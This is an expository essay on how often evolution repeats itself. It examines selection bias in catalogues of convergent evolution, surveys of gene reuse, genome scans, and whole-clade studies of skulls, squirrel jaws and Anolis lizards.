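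The rate of convergence among the same animals is therefore 100, 75, 50 or 0 per cent, depending on the description. A biologist who chooses the description after seeing the animals can get any of these rates.

Conway Morris would choose the first row. According to Losos and Ricklefs, he replied to Gould that we should expect something to fill the role, but not identical forms. By that standard, the aye-aye supports his view. But a claim about roles cannot support structural necessity, because the animals fill the role with different structures. *Convergence and Reducibility as Transferability Filters in Biomimetic Design*, a 2026 article for engineers who want to copy designs from nature, makes this distinction for practical reasons. If many lineages perform the same function, the problem is real, but an engineer still doesn't know which solution to copy.

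Even the 100 per cent in the first row comes from a selected sample. Losos and Ricklefs wanted to show the variety of replacements for woodpeckers, so they chose only places that had a replacement. The sample leaves out islands that have trees and grubs but no woodpecker-like animal, and such islands would count against Conway Morris's claim about roles.

Madagascar also shows how one place can supply examples for opposite lists. Barlow's entry for woodpeckers records that birds of the vanga family on Madagascar independently evolved adaptations for pecking wood. Her list has no entry for non-convergence, where she could have put the aye-aye, which lives on the same island. Losos and Ricklefs, who were illustrating variety, chose the aye-aye and did not mention the wood-pecking vangas.

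Losos gives many other examples of species that share a way of life but have different adaptations for it. His Nautilus essay *Why Hasn’t Evolution Made Another Platypus?* (2017) describes burrowing rodents, of which there are more than 250 species. Many dig with strong forelimbs and long claws. Others dig with protruding teeth, then either kick the soil away or pack it into the tunnel wall with a spade-shaped snout. Cheetahs and African wild dogs hunt the same prey, the cheetah by sprinting and the dogs by running it to exhaustion.

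Losos distinguishes two situations that are easy to confuse. The cheetah and the wild dog do different things to reach the same end, while fishes called wrasses do the same thing with different parts, because jaws of many shapes can produce the same suction. Wrasses therefore count as divergent by jaw shape but convergent by suction. Whether they are a counterexample to a claim that some feature is necessary depends on which of the two the claim is about.

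Losos gives two reasons in Nautilus why natural selection doesn't bring every lineage to the best design: two designs may be equally good, or a lineage may be unable to reach the better one. The fastest swimmers propel themselves with a muscular tail, but birds lost their long bony tails more than a hundred million years ago. A bird that takes to the water already has feet and wings that push it along a little, and selection can improve those. A short stump of a tail would only get in the way, so selection would remove it long before it became useful. We therefore can't conclude that wings or feet are the best way to swim just because penguins use their wings and cormorants use their feet.

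### The opposite list

Losos writes that it would be "just as easy" to catalogue species without counterparts. His examples include kangaroos, which eat the plants that deer and bison eat elsewhere but look nothing like those animals, as well as koalas, giraffes, elephants, penguins, chameleons and, above all, the platypus. Blount and colleagues, including Losos, add octopuses, kiwis, humans and their extinct relatives, and *Welwitschia*, a desert plant with only two leaves.

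These examples are as hand-picked as the convergences, and several are disputable. Losos says nothing like the koala has existed anywhere else, and he also cites the upside-down tree sloth as unique. But Losos and Ricklefs list extinct lemurs from Madagascar that were "potentially convergent" with both koalas and tree sloths. In the Nautilus essay, the kiwi is a bird that sniffs out small prey on the forest floor at night, much as hedgehogs and shrews do, and people call it an honorary mammal. Barlow's catalogue lists the platypus's bill as convergent with a duck's.

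Koalas live in eucalyptus trees and eat the poisonous leaves, and eucalyptus grows naturally only in Australia. Other mammals may therefore never have had the chance to live this way, in which case the koala belongs in neither list. Losos accepts this as a possible explanation for the koala but rejects it for the platypus, because North America has a similar climate and many streams with crayfish. His argument about the platypus is the right kind, because it identifies a place where the trait could have evolved and didn't. However, he argues this way for one animal at a time, after choosing the animal for its oddity.

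People can also hand-pick whole islands as evidence. Blount and colleagues point to New Zealand, which had no land mammals except bats and ended up with giant flightless birds, carnivorous parrots and a bat that forages on the ground. Someone arguing that evolution is repeatable would point to the *Anolis* lizards of the Caribbean.

Losos acknowledges this, describing the history of the debate as "compiling lists and telling stories", in which he would mention the platypus and an opponent would answer with convergent hedgehogs. Blount and colleagues also concede that the evidence amounts to two lists, from which nobody can draw a satisfactory quantitative conclusion. But Losos also writes that species in similar environments fail to converge "seemingly just as often, maybe more often". This is a claim about a rate, and Losos, like Conway Morris, has no denominator to support his claim.

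Losos's counter-list is still useful against claims that a trait is necessary, no matter how he found its entries. The rodents alone show that a mammal doesn't need big claws to dig.

### Innovations that seem to have happened once

Some apparent one-offs may be convergences whose other instances have disappeared. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij argued this in 2006 after comparing 23 innovations that biologists had considered unique with 55 that had evolved repeatedly. Live Science gives the genetic code, sex, feathers, turtle shells and human language as examples of the first group, and multicellularity, eyes, ears and the injection of venom as examples of the second. Most of the unique innovations were more than half a billion years old, while many of the repeated ones had appeared much later. (Language is an obvious exception, and feathers and turtle shells are also younger than that.)

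Vermeij's explanation is that evidence disappears with time. Small groups die out, their fossils erode or never form, and the one lineage that left descendants looks like the only one that ever had the trait. Suppose an innovation arose independently in five lineages, each with a 10 per cent chance of leaving recognisable evidence. If we know of the innovation at all, there is an 80 per cent chance that we know of only one origin. If each lineage instead has an 80 per cent chance of leaving evidence, as might be the case for a recent innovation, the chance that the innovation looks unique is less than 1 per cent. Two innovations that arose equally often could therefore end up in different columns of Vermeij's comparison because one is older.

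This bias hides convergences, so it runs in the opposite direction to the one in the catalogues. According to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, evolutionary biologists generally take an innovation's lack of parallels as a sign that it was unlikely to evolve. If Vermeij is right, the apparent uniqueness of a very old innovation is weak evidence that it was unlikely to evolve.

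An easy innovation can also look unique because the first organisms to evolve it keep others from doing so, even if no fossils have been lost. The ability to live on light evolved twice, early in the history of life. One system uses chlorophyll and the other uses retinal, a pigment related to vitamin A. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* argues that these two systems filled the available ways of living on light, so any newcomer would have had to compete with organisms that were already good at it. On this account, later lineages shouldn't count as failures, because they never had a fair opportunity to evolve a third system. The case also fits poorly with structural necessity, because the two systems are fundamentally different.

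We can't determine from the age pattern alone which explanation is right. Lost evidence and early occupation of a niche would both make the unique innovations older on average. So might a real difference in difficulty, if the hardest steps happened to be early ones such as the origin of the genetic code.

Vermeij went further than arguing that uniqueness is poor evidence. UC Davis' *Life, the Remake* reports his view that photosynthesis, seeds, mineralised bones and even human language are such good ideas that they would reappear in a replay, at different times and in somewhat different forms. Lost fossils make this possible, but they don't provide the missing examples. They also can't explain why recent innovations such as language appear only once, since the recent record is better. Lost fossils hide divergent cases as well as convergent ones, because an extinct lineage that left no trace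 may have evolved the same structure as the survivors or a structure nobody has imagined for the same task. In the odds formula, lost fossils reduce both inclusion probabilities, and the share of convergent cases changes only if one kind is harder to preserve than the other.

We can't use Vermeij's own totals as a rate either. Of his 78 innovations, 55 (71 per cent) are repeated, but he did not draw the 78 at random from all the innovations in the history of life. The repeated and unique innovations also differ in how broadly people describe them. Feathers and turtle shells are particular structures, whereas multicellularity is a general condition that lineages can reach in many ways. If we replaced "feathers" with "a surface for flying", a unique innovation would become a repeated one.

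### The best case for Conway Morris

Conway Morris has a good reply to the complaint that he lacks a denominator. He doesn't need an exact one to refute the idea that anything could have happened. Suppose that a million designs for an eye worked equally well, and that each lineage was equally likely to evolve any of them. Vertebrates, squid, some jellyfish, some snails and certain plankton all have camera eyes. Even if 10,000 lineages had the opportunity to evolve an eye, the probability that any five would evolve the same design is less than one in a million. We could be wrong about the number of lineages by a large factor and still reject the supposition.

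The argument depends on how alike the eyes are. If "camera eye" is such a broad label that there are only 1,000 distinct kinds of eye, assigning 10,000 lineages at random would put an average of ten in each kind, and five matches would be unremarkable. Shared developmental genes would also make matches more likely than chance alone would. So the best evidence for Conway Morris is a small number of detailed resemblances between very distant relatives, and adding hundreds of looser ones to the Map of Life does little to strengthen his case.

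He can also fairly say that several biases work against him. Trees built to need the fewest changes minimise convergence, old instances leave no fossils, and very close resemblances, like that of the two sea snakes, can be mistaken for evidence of common ancestry. Losos, who disagrees with him about how predictable evolution is, credits him with showing that convergence is much more common than biologists had realised. Catalogues leave out every divergent case, but they also miss an unknown number of convergences, so the direction of the overall bias in the record of life is less certain than the direction of the bias in the catalogues.

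Conway Morris goes further than these arguments allow. He told BlueSci that if anyone named a trait with a single origin, he would call it convergent, though he added that parallels in other systems are at least a reason to keep an open mind about an apparently unique trait. With a loose enough standard of resemblance, he could probably find a parallel for any trait, but then no animal could count against his view and the parallels would not be evidence for it. In his later book *The Runes of Evolution*, he argues that extraterrestrials resembling humans should have evolved on other Earth-like planets, and the University of Cambridge quotes him as puzzled that we seem to be alone. Evidence that some designs are strongly favoured is not enough to support that prediction. He would also need to estimate the probability that a lineage with the opportunity to become something like a human will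 do so, and the Earth provides one success and no agreed number of attempts.

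## Surveys of the published research on repeated evolution

Researchers doing a systematic literature search select papers by a rule instead of relying on memory. They choose a database, search terms and inclusion criteria, then include every paper that qualifies, regardless of how interesting it is. Anyone can repeat the search, and the same criteria can apply to papers reporting divergence and papers reporting convergence.

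However, a search can only find cases that somebody has studied, published and described in words that match the search terms. Each of these steps can favour convergent cases, and the effects multiply. If biologists are twice as likely to publish a convergent case, and the search terms are one and a half times as likely to match the paper, convergent cases are three times as likely to enter the survey. If 50 per cent of cases are truly convergent, they will then make up 75 per cent of the survey, even if the reviewers follow their rules perfectly.

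### Gene reuse in 25 papers

Two populations that evolve the same trait sometimes do so through changes in the same gene, which biologists call gene reuse. In *The probability of genetic parallelism and convergence in natural populations*, Conte, Arnegard and colleagues (2012) set out to measure how often this happens. Their question resembles asking whether two networks that have learned the same behaviour produce it with the same circuit.

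One survey searched a large database for evolutionary biology papers that dealt with genes and had a word beginning with "parallel" or "converg" in the title. Of the 1,612 publications found, 25 met the survey's criteria. A paper had to present original data on wild populations and good evidence of the direction in which the trait had evolved. The trait also had to belong to the whole organism, because choosing a protein as the trait practically determines the gene.

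Another criterion was that biologists had to know the trait had evolved repeatedly before they found the genes behind it. Otherwise, someone could notice that the same gene had changed in two species, then look for a trait they shared, and report a case that could never have counted against gene reuse.

Conte and colleagues also did not add other cases of repeated evolution that the 25 papers cited, since researchers who find a familiar gene may tend to cite other finds of the same gene. Their search turned up three groups of animals that had lost pigment through changes in *Mc1r*: beach mice, the lizards of White Sands and Mexican cavefish. They left out several other well-known *Mc1r* cases that the search had missed. This rule prevents citations between papers on a famous gene from adding entries, but it can't correct for the problem Losos raised about *Mc1r*, that researchers probably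 check a famous gene first.

The weakest rule is the one that selects studies by words in their titles. Conte and colleagues expected their search terms to catch studies regardless of outcome, and they note that the search found several in which the genes differed. This shows that studies with divergent results could be included, but not that they were as likely to be included as those with convergent results. A later mapping study, *Quantitative trait locus analysis of body shape divergence in nine-spined sticklebacks*, found that the regions of the genome with large effects did not match those from earlier work on this and related species. Its title contains neither "parallel" nor "convergent", so the same search would miss it. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but researchers who find the same gene twice have an obvious reason to put "parallel" in the title.

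### Measuring the overlap

Two species may share some of the genes behind a trait but not others. Conte and colleagues therefore used a measure called proportional similarity. For each gene, they took its share of the change in the trait in each species, kept the smaller of the two shares, and added these up:

similarity = Σ min(*p*₁, *p*₂)

For example, suppose gene 1 accounts for 60 per cent of the change in species A and gene 2 for 40 per cent, while species B uses only gene 1. The smaller share is 0.6 for gene 1 and 0 for gene 2, so the similarity is 0.6. To compare this pair with a more distant species C, we average A and B, which gives 0.8 for gene 1 and 0.2 for gene 2. If C uses only gene 2, its similarity to the pair is 0.2.

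The 25 papers used two kinds of method. In a mapping study, researchers usually cross the new form with the ancestral one and search the whole genome of the offspring for regions inherited along with the trait. In a candidate-gene study, they choose one or a few genes in advance and test whether those genes are involved in the trait. Conte and colleagues analysed the two kinds of study separately.

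| Average gene reuse | Mapping studies | Candidate-gene studies |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Populations that started from the same ancestral form | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Lineages that started from different ancestral forms | 0.24 | 0.51 |

Reuse also fell with the age of the common ancestor. It was about 0.8 for the most recent ancestors in both kinds of study. For ancestors about 100 million years old, it was about 0.1 in mapping studies and 0.4 in candidate-gene studies.

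These figures are high, given that a trait could depend on dozens of genes. We would expect a value of 0.32 if the trait evolved in each lineage through one of about three equally likely genes, at random, since 1 ÷ 0.32 is 3.1. But the figures come from few studies. The standard error of the mapping estimate is 0.10, so a 95 per cent interval would run from roughly 0.12 to 0.52, and Conte and colleagues warn that the standard errors are themselves only a rough guide.

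Frequent reuse also doesn't mean that a gene is necessary. Conte and colleagues cite work by Streisfeld and Rausher on the intensity of flower colour. Of 69 spontaneous mutations that changed the intensity, 37 were in genes for the enzymes that make the pigment and 32 were in regulators of those genes. In all seven cases where researchers had mapped a difference that evolved in nature, the change was in a regulator. If the evolved changes were a random sample of the spontaneous mutations, the chance that all seven would be in regulators would be less than 1 per cent. So changes to the enzymes can alter the colour, but evolution seems to strongly favour changes to the regulators. This comparison is unusually informative because it includes kinds of mutation that could have produced the evolved differences but didn't.

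### Why candidate genes give a higher figure

The gap between 0.32 and 0.55 could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10), but there are good reasons to expect candidate-gene studies to overstate reuse. Suppose one gene accounts for 30 per cent of a trait in each of two species, and the other 70 per cent comes from different genes in each. A mapping study that found every gene would give a similarity of 0.3. A candidate-gene study of the shared gene would give 1, because it records only whether the gene is involved. A study of one of the other genes would give 0, but researchers usually choose a gene because it already has a known effect elsewhere.

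Publication bias probably widens the gap. Conte and colleagues suspect that researchers often leave a study unpublished when their candidate gene turns out not to matter. Mapping studies are less prone to this bias because they can be published whichever gene they find, even one not previously linked to the trait.

Two practices could have inflated the mapping figure. Many teams searched the whole genome in only one pair of populations and then checked whether the same region was responsible in the others, which is close to testing a candidate gene. Where nobody had identified the gene itself, Conte and colleagues counted overlapping regions as the same gene, although a region can contain many. On the other hand, errors in measuring each gene's share tend to lower the similarity, and so does counting duplicate copies of a gene as different genes, as they did. This lower figure still seems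 the better estimate, but it isn't clear how far off it is or in which direction.

### Only traits that evolved twice

Both figures measure how often two lineages used the same gene, given that both evolved the trait. Lineages that faced the same conditions but evolved a different trait, or none, are not in the survey.

Suppose one population of fish has moved into caves and lost its pigment, and a second population then colonises similar caves. If the second population has a 90 per cent chance of losing its pigment, the chance that it does so through the same gene is 0.9 × 0.32, or about 29 per cent. If it has a 20 per cent chance, the answer is about 6 per cent. A survey limited to populations that lost their pigment would give 0.32 in both cases.

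The condition is reasonable for some questions. To learn whether a trait requires a particular gene, we should look at lineages that have the trait, and according to the survey, it often doesn't. But we can't use 0.32 or 0.55 as an estimate of how repeatable evolution is, because that would treat the repetition of the trait as certain.

### Reports of repeated evolution among distant relatives

Ord and Summers (2015), in *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation*, surveyed traits in living animals to find out whether repeated evolution is rarer among more distantly related lineages, as Gould's view predicts. Their search of papers from 2003 to 2012 returned 2,602 articles, which they narrowed to 96.

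They sorted the cases into three types. In parallel evolution, the lineages evolved a similar form through the same genetic mechanism. In convergent evolution, they evolved a similar form, probably through different genetic mechanisms, although 87 of the 96 papers had not examined the genetics. In functional redundancy, they evolved different forms that do the same job, like the wrasses whose differently shaped jaws produce the same suction. This survey is more useful than a catalogue because the functionally redundant cases are divergent.

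The number of reports of repeated evolution fell steeply as evolutionary distance increased. If relatedness made no difference, most reports should involve distant relatives, because any large group contains far more pairs of distant relatives than pairs of close ones. Ord and Summers checked this against evolutionary trees of more than 5,000 mammals and 4,000 lizards and snakes. Among mammals whose common ancestor lived within the last 10 million years, reports of repeated changes in anatomy were almost 80 times as frequent as expected.

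The decline was clear for anatomy but weak or absent for behaviour and physiology. Functionally redundant traits also showed no decline, and appeared among close and distant relatives alike. Ord and Summers concluded that Gould was broadly right about anatomy over long periods, but that distant relatives often reach the same function by different means.

The survey's baseline uses the wrong denominator because it counts every pair of species, not just the pairs that faced the same pressure and that somebody compared. Most biologists specialise in one group of animals, so they compare close relatives much more often than distant ones. Ord and Summers acknowledge this, and they treated any 20-million-year interval without a report as missing data instead of as evidence that nothing had converged. That seems sensible, but they counted an interval with a single report as evidence that convergence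 was rare, when it deserves nearly as much caution as an interval with none.

### Would publication bias affect every category alike?

Ord and Summers answer this objection by arguing that a bias in publication or research would presumably affect all types of repeated evolution and all kinds of trait. If such a bias had produced the decline seen in anatomical traits, the same decline should appear across all of them, but it doesn't.

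This rules out a bias that is the same for every category, but the probability of inclusion could easily depend on both the type of case and the distance between the lineages. Suppose that convergence and functional redundancy are equally common at every distance, with 100 cases of each among close relatives and 100 of each among distant ones. Suppose also that specialists notice 40 per cent of the convergences among close relatives and 10 per cent of those among distant relatives. To notice functional redundancy, somebody has to measure what a structure does, which happens in 10 per cent of cases at any distance. The literature will then contain 40 close and 10 distant convergences, and 10 cases of redundancy at each distance. A reviewer would see convergence decline with distance while redundancy held steady, which is what Ord and Summers found, even though neither varies with distance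 in nature.

Ord and Summers's methods show that the categories did not have equal chances of inclusion. They searched for terms for functional redundancy, but found so few cases that they asked two experts for more and accepted four studies from before 2003. Many of the original researchers had also not distinguished redundancy from ordinary convergence, so Ord and Summers reclassified cases from the descriptions of the animals. Biologists have a familiar name for finding the same jaw in two fishes, but they may not recognise two different jaws with the same effect as something to name.

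Even after this extra searching, functional redundancy made up less than 20 per cent of the papers, a share that Ord and Summers think is unlikely to reflect biological reality. At 20 per cent, similar solutions would be reported four times as often as different ones. The two would be equally common in nature if similar solutions were four times as likely to be included in the survey. The small number of redundant cases is also a reason to doubt that distance has no effect on them, since a decline is hard to detect in a small sample.

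### The measured size of publication bias

Yang, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues (2023), in *Publication bias impacts on effect size, statistical power, and magnitude (Type M)*, re-examined 87 meta-analyses in ecology and evolutionary biology for signs of selective publication. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies of one question. If researchers publish small studies mainly when the results are striking, the small studies in a meta-analysis will report larger effects than the large ones. Yang and colleagues found clear evidence of this pattern in 17 per cent of the meta-analyses. In 15 per cent, the reported effect shrank over the years, as it would if striking results were published first.

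Those percentages are modest, but a single meta-analysis often has too few studies to reveal either pattern, and both were clear when the team combined all 87 meta-analyses. After the team corrected for them, 33 of the 50 average effects that had been statistically significant no longer were. Some of these probably lost significance because the correction adds uncertainty, so the result doesn't mean that two-thirds of the findings were false.

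This doesn't give us the ratio of inclusion probabilities for convergent and divergent cases. The meta-analyses covered many questions in ecology and evolution, and the tests detect only biases that vary with a study's size or date. If biologists had consistently failed to write up divergent solutions, regardless of date or sample size, these tests would not detect the bias.

Yang and colleagues also found that a typical study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting the effect it sought, or 15 per cent after the correction. Low power can make gene reuse look rarer than it is. If a gene contributes to a trait in two species, and a study of each has a 23 per cent chance of detecting it, both studies will find the gene only about 5 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the reuse will be missed or will look like divergence. Selective publication can therefore raise a survey's estimate of gene reuse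 while low power lowers it, and the two errors need not cancel out.

### Scanning whole genomes

Genome scans avoid one kind of selection bias because researchers test sites across the genome instead of choosing a gene in advance. They compare two populations that live in different conditions, such as a lake and a stream, and list the outliers, which are sites where the populations differ unusually strongly. They then repeat this with another pair of populations and count the outliers that appear on both lists. They can publish the result even if the lists share no outliers.

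Fraser and Whiting (2019) reviewed this work in *What can be learned by scanning the genome for molecular convergence*. They found 441 studies and kept 34, which made 238 comparisons between pairs of scans, 120 of them in one study. To put the results on one scale, they divided the observed overlap by the overlap expected by chance. If two scans each list 5 per cent of all sites, then 5 per cent of the sites on one list should appear on the other by chance. If 10 per cent do, the ratio is 2.

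On average, the overlap between lists of outlier sites was about seven times the chance level, but it ranged from zero to more than 240 times. An overlap of seven times chance can still be a small share of each list. If each list contains 1 per cent of all sites, for example, the lists share only about 7 per cent of their outliers.

The amount of overlap also depended on study design. Scans along a gradient, such as a range of latitudes, found much more overlap than scans of paired populations, and there was some evidence that sampling more individuals increased it. Fraser and Whiting suggest that weaker studies have more false outliers, which fall in random places and dilute the true overlap. However, mutation and recombination rates vary along the genome, and two species that share the same pattern of variation may show false outliers in the same places. Overlap above chance therefore doesn't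 prove gene reuse, and low overlap may reflect a weak study rather than divergence.

Scans also usually find genes without showing which traits they affect, a limitation Conte and colleagues identified when such work was new. Two populations may have changed the same gene for different reasons, which the list of outliers will not distinguish from simple reuse. They may also have evolved the same trait through different genes, which the list will not distinguish from simple divergence.

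The search for the genes behind echolocation shows why studies of convergence need a good baseline for how much occurs by chance. *The genetic foundations of convergent traits* (Allard and Kumar, 2026) describes a scan that found signs of convergence between echolocating mammals at more than 200 places in the genome. Other researchers then applied the same method to species that don't share the trait, such as echolocating bats and cows, and found about as much convergence. Proteins often change in the same way by chance, and the original scan had not allowed for enough of this. Researchers using later methods did find that hearing genes had converged more than others, so the first conclusion was partly right, but the number of places was not evidence for it.

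Allard and Kumar write that "it is uncertain how frequently genetic convergence occurs at all", whether in single sites, genes or larger systems, and that publication bias probably inflates the impression that most shared traits have a shared genetic basis. They also explain that negative results are hard to interpret because each method detects only certain kinds of genetic change. A scan for identical changes in a protein, for example, will miss a gene that changed in a different place or became more active. It is hard to measure how much the methods miss because we don't fully understand the genetics of any complex convergent trait, so we have none to test them on.

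Some researchers argue that there is little room for truly unique solutions once we count shared pathways, the groups of genes that work together. But almost any set of solutions will count as convergent if the category is broad enough. When birds adapted to high altitude, their haemoglobin became better at binding oxygen, mostly through different changes in each species, so they converged on the same gene but mostly not on the same sites in the protein. *Distinct Genes with Similar Functions Underlie Convergent Evolution in Myotis Bat Ecomorphs* uses a broader category, gene function, to compare bats that evolved similar ways of foraging through different genes.

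### Newer estimates of gene reuse

Recent estimates vary as much as the older ones. *Parallel evolution of integrated craniofacial traits in trophic specialist pupfishes* reports that five of six regions affecting head shape were the same in fish from different lakes. It contrasts this with the 32 to 55 per cent from Conte and colleagues and with the 43 per cent of regions that overlapped between at least two populations in a stickleback study. But with only six regions, the true share could be from about 36 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. The pupfish study also counted a region as shared even if it affected a closely correlated trait rather than the same one.

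A count of shared genes can be hard to interpret on its own. *Repeated genetic adaptation under demographic limits in kiwifruit* identifies 2,092 candidate genes for climate adaptation shared by two species. To know whether that is a lot, we need the length of each species' list and the number of genes tested. For example, two random lists of 9,000 genes from a genome of 40,000 would share about 2,025. In *Identifying the Degree of Gene Reuse During Repeated Adaptation*, Chaturvedi, Digumarthi and Setia (2025) therefore recommend a five-step procedure that ends with a comparison with chance. They also note that most of the evidence for repeated adaptation comes from traits with simple genetics, such as those controlled by one gene of large effect. When many genes of small effect contribute to a trait, different combinations can produce the same result, so we should expect less reuse than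 the classic examples suggest.

Bohutínská and Peichel, in *Divergence time shapes gene reuse during repeated adaptation*, find that many genomic studies show more gene reuse between recently separated lineages, but that the relationship is less clear for older ones. Among closely related sunflower species, *Repeatability of adaptation in sunflowers* found more repetition than chance would produce, but also many signals of adaptation that appeared in only one species.

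The most ambitious of the newer studies, *The genetic architecture of repeated local adaptation to climate* (Whiting, Booker and colleagues, 2024), started from raw DNA data instead of published conclusions. The data covered 25 plant species, from conifers to *Arabidopsis*, a small weed that geneticists often study. Each dataset needed enough DNA coverage, known locations and at least five populations spread along a gradient. None of these rules depended on whether anyone had found gene reuse in the species. The team then processed all the data in the same way and tested 8,470 families of related genes for links with 21 measures of climate.

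They found 108 gene families repeatedly linked to climate across species, about three times as many as expected by chance. Their lenient threshold allows up to half of such hits to be false, so the total is more reliable than any single family on the list. Unlike Conte and colleagues, they saw no sign that closely related species shared more of them. This may be because they could test only families present in at least 20 of the species, and genes that have survived so widely may also have kept the same function.

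The 108 families are 1.3 per cent of the 8,470 tested, but we can't compare this figure with 32 per cent because most of the families tested may have nothing to do with climate. To calculate gene reuse, we would need to know how many families helped at least one species to adapt, which is hard to establish because the signals are weak. The number of repeated families fell most when the team removed species whose samples covered more of their natural range, which suggests that better sampling of the other species would reveal more reuse.

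## Whole groups of species and replicated laboratory evolution

Biologists can avoid much of this bias by deciding which cases to count before they know how the cases turned out. They can take a whole group of species, sort them by way of life, and measure how alike the species with the same way of life are. Or they can start several populations from one ancestor and let them evolve in the same conditions. In both designs, a species or population that evolves in an unusual way stays in the data, so convergent and divergent cases should be equally likely to be included.

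### Skull shape and diet

In *The limits of convergence*, Melstrom, Angielczyk and colleagues (2021) measured the skulls of 156 living species: 89 mammals, 47 lepidosaurs (lizards and the tuatara) and 20 crocodiles and their relatives. They sorted the animals into carnivores, insectivores, herbivores and omnivores, and asked whether animals with the same diet have similar skulls. They recorded each skull's shape by marking matching points on photographs from above and from the side, then tracing the outlines between those points.

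Membership of one of the three groups accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in skull shape seen from above and 39 per cent from the side, and plant-eating lizards had skulls like those of other lizards. After the team allowed for ancestry, diet accounted for only 3 and 4 per cent, and the effect was statistically significant only in the side view.

These percentages don't measure how often species converged. Suppose that half the herbivores evolved longer snouts and the other half shorter ones. The average herbivore would look the same and diet would explain nothing, even though the animals in each half had converged with one another. Something like this did happen. Horses, kangaroos, deer and cottontail rabbits evolved long skulls independently, and in the grazers among them the extra length probably makes room for rows of grinding teeth. Giant pandas, red pandas and wombats have short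 snouts, which give them a stronger bite for tough plants. Many carnivores also have short snouts and powerful bites, but crocodiles bite hard with long snouts, and monitor lizards have long snouts and weak bites.

A catalogue could list the long-skulled and short-skulled herbivores in separate entries. Both entries would be correct, but neither would show that a plant diet had led to opposite results. Melstrom and colleagues accept that their four diet categories are coarse, since "herbivore" covers animals that eat seaweed, grass, fruit or eucalyptus leaves. Finer categories might explain more, provided researchers choose them before looking at the skulls. Otherwise they could keep dividing the herbivores until every category contained animals with similar skulls.

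The sample is also incomplete. Melstrom and colleagues left out birds and turtles because they have no teeth, and whales, primates and snakes largely because their skulls are so modified that the matching points are hard to find. So skull shape, the outcome being studied, partly determined which animals were included. Earlier work using different measurements had reported a remarkable convergence between crocodiles and toothed whales, which this sample could not have detected. Including snakes might instead have added divergent cases. Melstrom and colleagues argue that neither whales nor snakes would have filled the gap around the crocodiles, because whales lack the crocodiles' enlarged palate bones and snakes have short snouts. That seems plausible, but we still don't know how including the missing groups would have changed the 3 and 4 per cent.

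### Squirrel jaws

A study of a single family can use finer diet categories and more closely matched animals. Zelditch, Ye and colleagues (2017), in *Rare ecomorphological convergence on a complex adaptive landscape*, studied 145 species in the squirrel family, which includes chipmunks, marmots and flying squirrels. They included every species for which they had jaws, DNA and dietary information. They assigned each species to one of eight diets according to the most challenging food it relies on, and compared the outlines of the lower jaws.

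Zelditch and colleagues expected convergence to be rare for two reasons. Jaws of different shapes can produce the same bite force, so eating hard food doesn't require a particular shape. Squirrels can also adapt to harder nuts by evolving bigger bodies, which strengthens their bite without changing the proportions of their jaws. The researchers predicted that jaws would converge mainly where the food is demanding and something limits body size, because changing shape is then the main option left.

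The diets evolved repeatedly, but the jaws mostly did not converge with them. Gouging bark arose at least seven times among ten species, and eating very hard nuts arose three times among four. Of the seven diets that the team tested as whole classes, only these two had produced more jaw convergence than they would expect in a family evolving at random. Diet and jaw also both converged in two smaller sets of species, which brings the total to four cases. Three of the four involve demanding food and restricted size.

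Before this study, biologists widely recognised only one convergence among squirrels, the miniature bark-gougers, and it turned out to be the best example. By the measure C1, the three smallest bark-gougers have closed 44 per cent of the greatest distance that ever separated their lineages. But the ten bark-gouging species don't all look alike. Their jaws fall into three clusters, and body size differs between the clusters.

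Jaws also converged about as often between species with different diets as between species with the same diet. For example, some small flying squirrels that eat nuts have jaws like those of African tree squirrels that eat seeds or softer plant food. Someone who saw only the jaws might conclude that a shared task had produced them. Zelditch and colleagues suggest that some jaws are versatile enough to serve several diets, in which case a lineage can change its diet without changing its jaw.

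Two diets out of seven is 29 per cent, but Zelditch and colleagues did not give this or any other figure as a frequency of convergence, partly because some diets have only four to six species. Even if the seven diets were a random sample of all possible diets, the true share could be anywhere from about 4 to 71 per cent. Zelditch and colleagues also had to choose which species to compare before running each test, so they may have missed some convergences.

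This family also shows why counting species exaggerates the number of independent trials. Grazing squirrels make up 23 per cent of the sample, or about 33 species, but grazing evolved only two or three times. If all the grazers had the same jaw, most of them would have inherited it. The ten bark-gouging species are better evidence about convergence than the grazers, because bark-gouging evolved at least seven times.

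### Anole lizards on islands and the mainland

The figure is much higher for the *Anolis* lizards of the Caribbean. Biologists recognise six repeated forms, or "ecomorphs", on the four large islands of Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico, and name them after habitats such as tree trunks, twigs or grass and bushes. In *Replaying The Tape Of Life* (Anole Annals, 2013), Losos notes that Jamaica has no grass-bush anoles and that neither Jamaica nor Puerto Rico has trunk anoles. So 21 of the 24 possible combinations of ecomorph and island exist, or 88 per cent.

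However, a form counts as an ecomorph only if it recurs, so this grid leaves out the forms that evolved on only one island. For example, Cuba has a group of anoles that look like chameleons and crush snails, and Hispaniola has one that lives in leaf litter. If we add these two forms to the grid, 23 of 32 combinations exist, or 72 per cent. Losos mentions other one-offs, and if there were ten in all, the share would fall to 48 per cent.

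Mahler, Ingram and colleagues avoided the problem in *Exceptional Convergence on the Macroevolutionary Landscape in Island Lizard Radiations* (2013) by comparing species without relying on the ecomorph labels. A group with many species will produce some lookalikes by chance, as they explained in a conference abstract, *Testing for exceptional among-island convergence in Greater Antillean Anolis*. They therefore measured traits such as limb length, head length and number of toe-pad scales, found each species' closest match on another island, and compared these matches with simulations of random evolution. The real matches were much closer on average. Using a second method, which detects separate lineages evolving towards the same body form, they also found far more convergence than chance would produce.

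This is strong evidence, with the one-offs included, that the resemblance between the islands is real. But an average can be low even if a minority of species have no good match, so the test doesn't measure the share of species that converged. Some of the mismatches may reflect a lack of opportunity. Mahler and colleagues found that area affects whether lineages evolve new forms, and some ecomorphs are missing from the two smaller islands.

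Mainland anoles in Central and South America are a useful comparison because they are related to the island lizards and have many of the same perches. *The existence and evolution of morphotypes in Anolis lizards* notes that most detailed studies of ecomorphs have covered islands. Biologists have often assumed that mainland anoles diverge less into specialised forms because they face more predators and competitors. *Evolution of the locomotor skeleton in Anolis lizards* partly supports this. By its measure, limb skeletons vary about a third more on the large islands than in the principal mainland group it compared them with. *When adaptive radiations collide*, by Patton, Harmon and colleagues, likewise reports different evolutionary paths on islands and the mainland, as well as differences within each.

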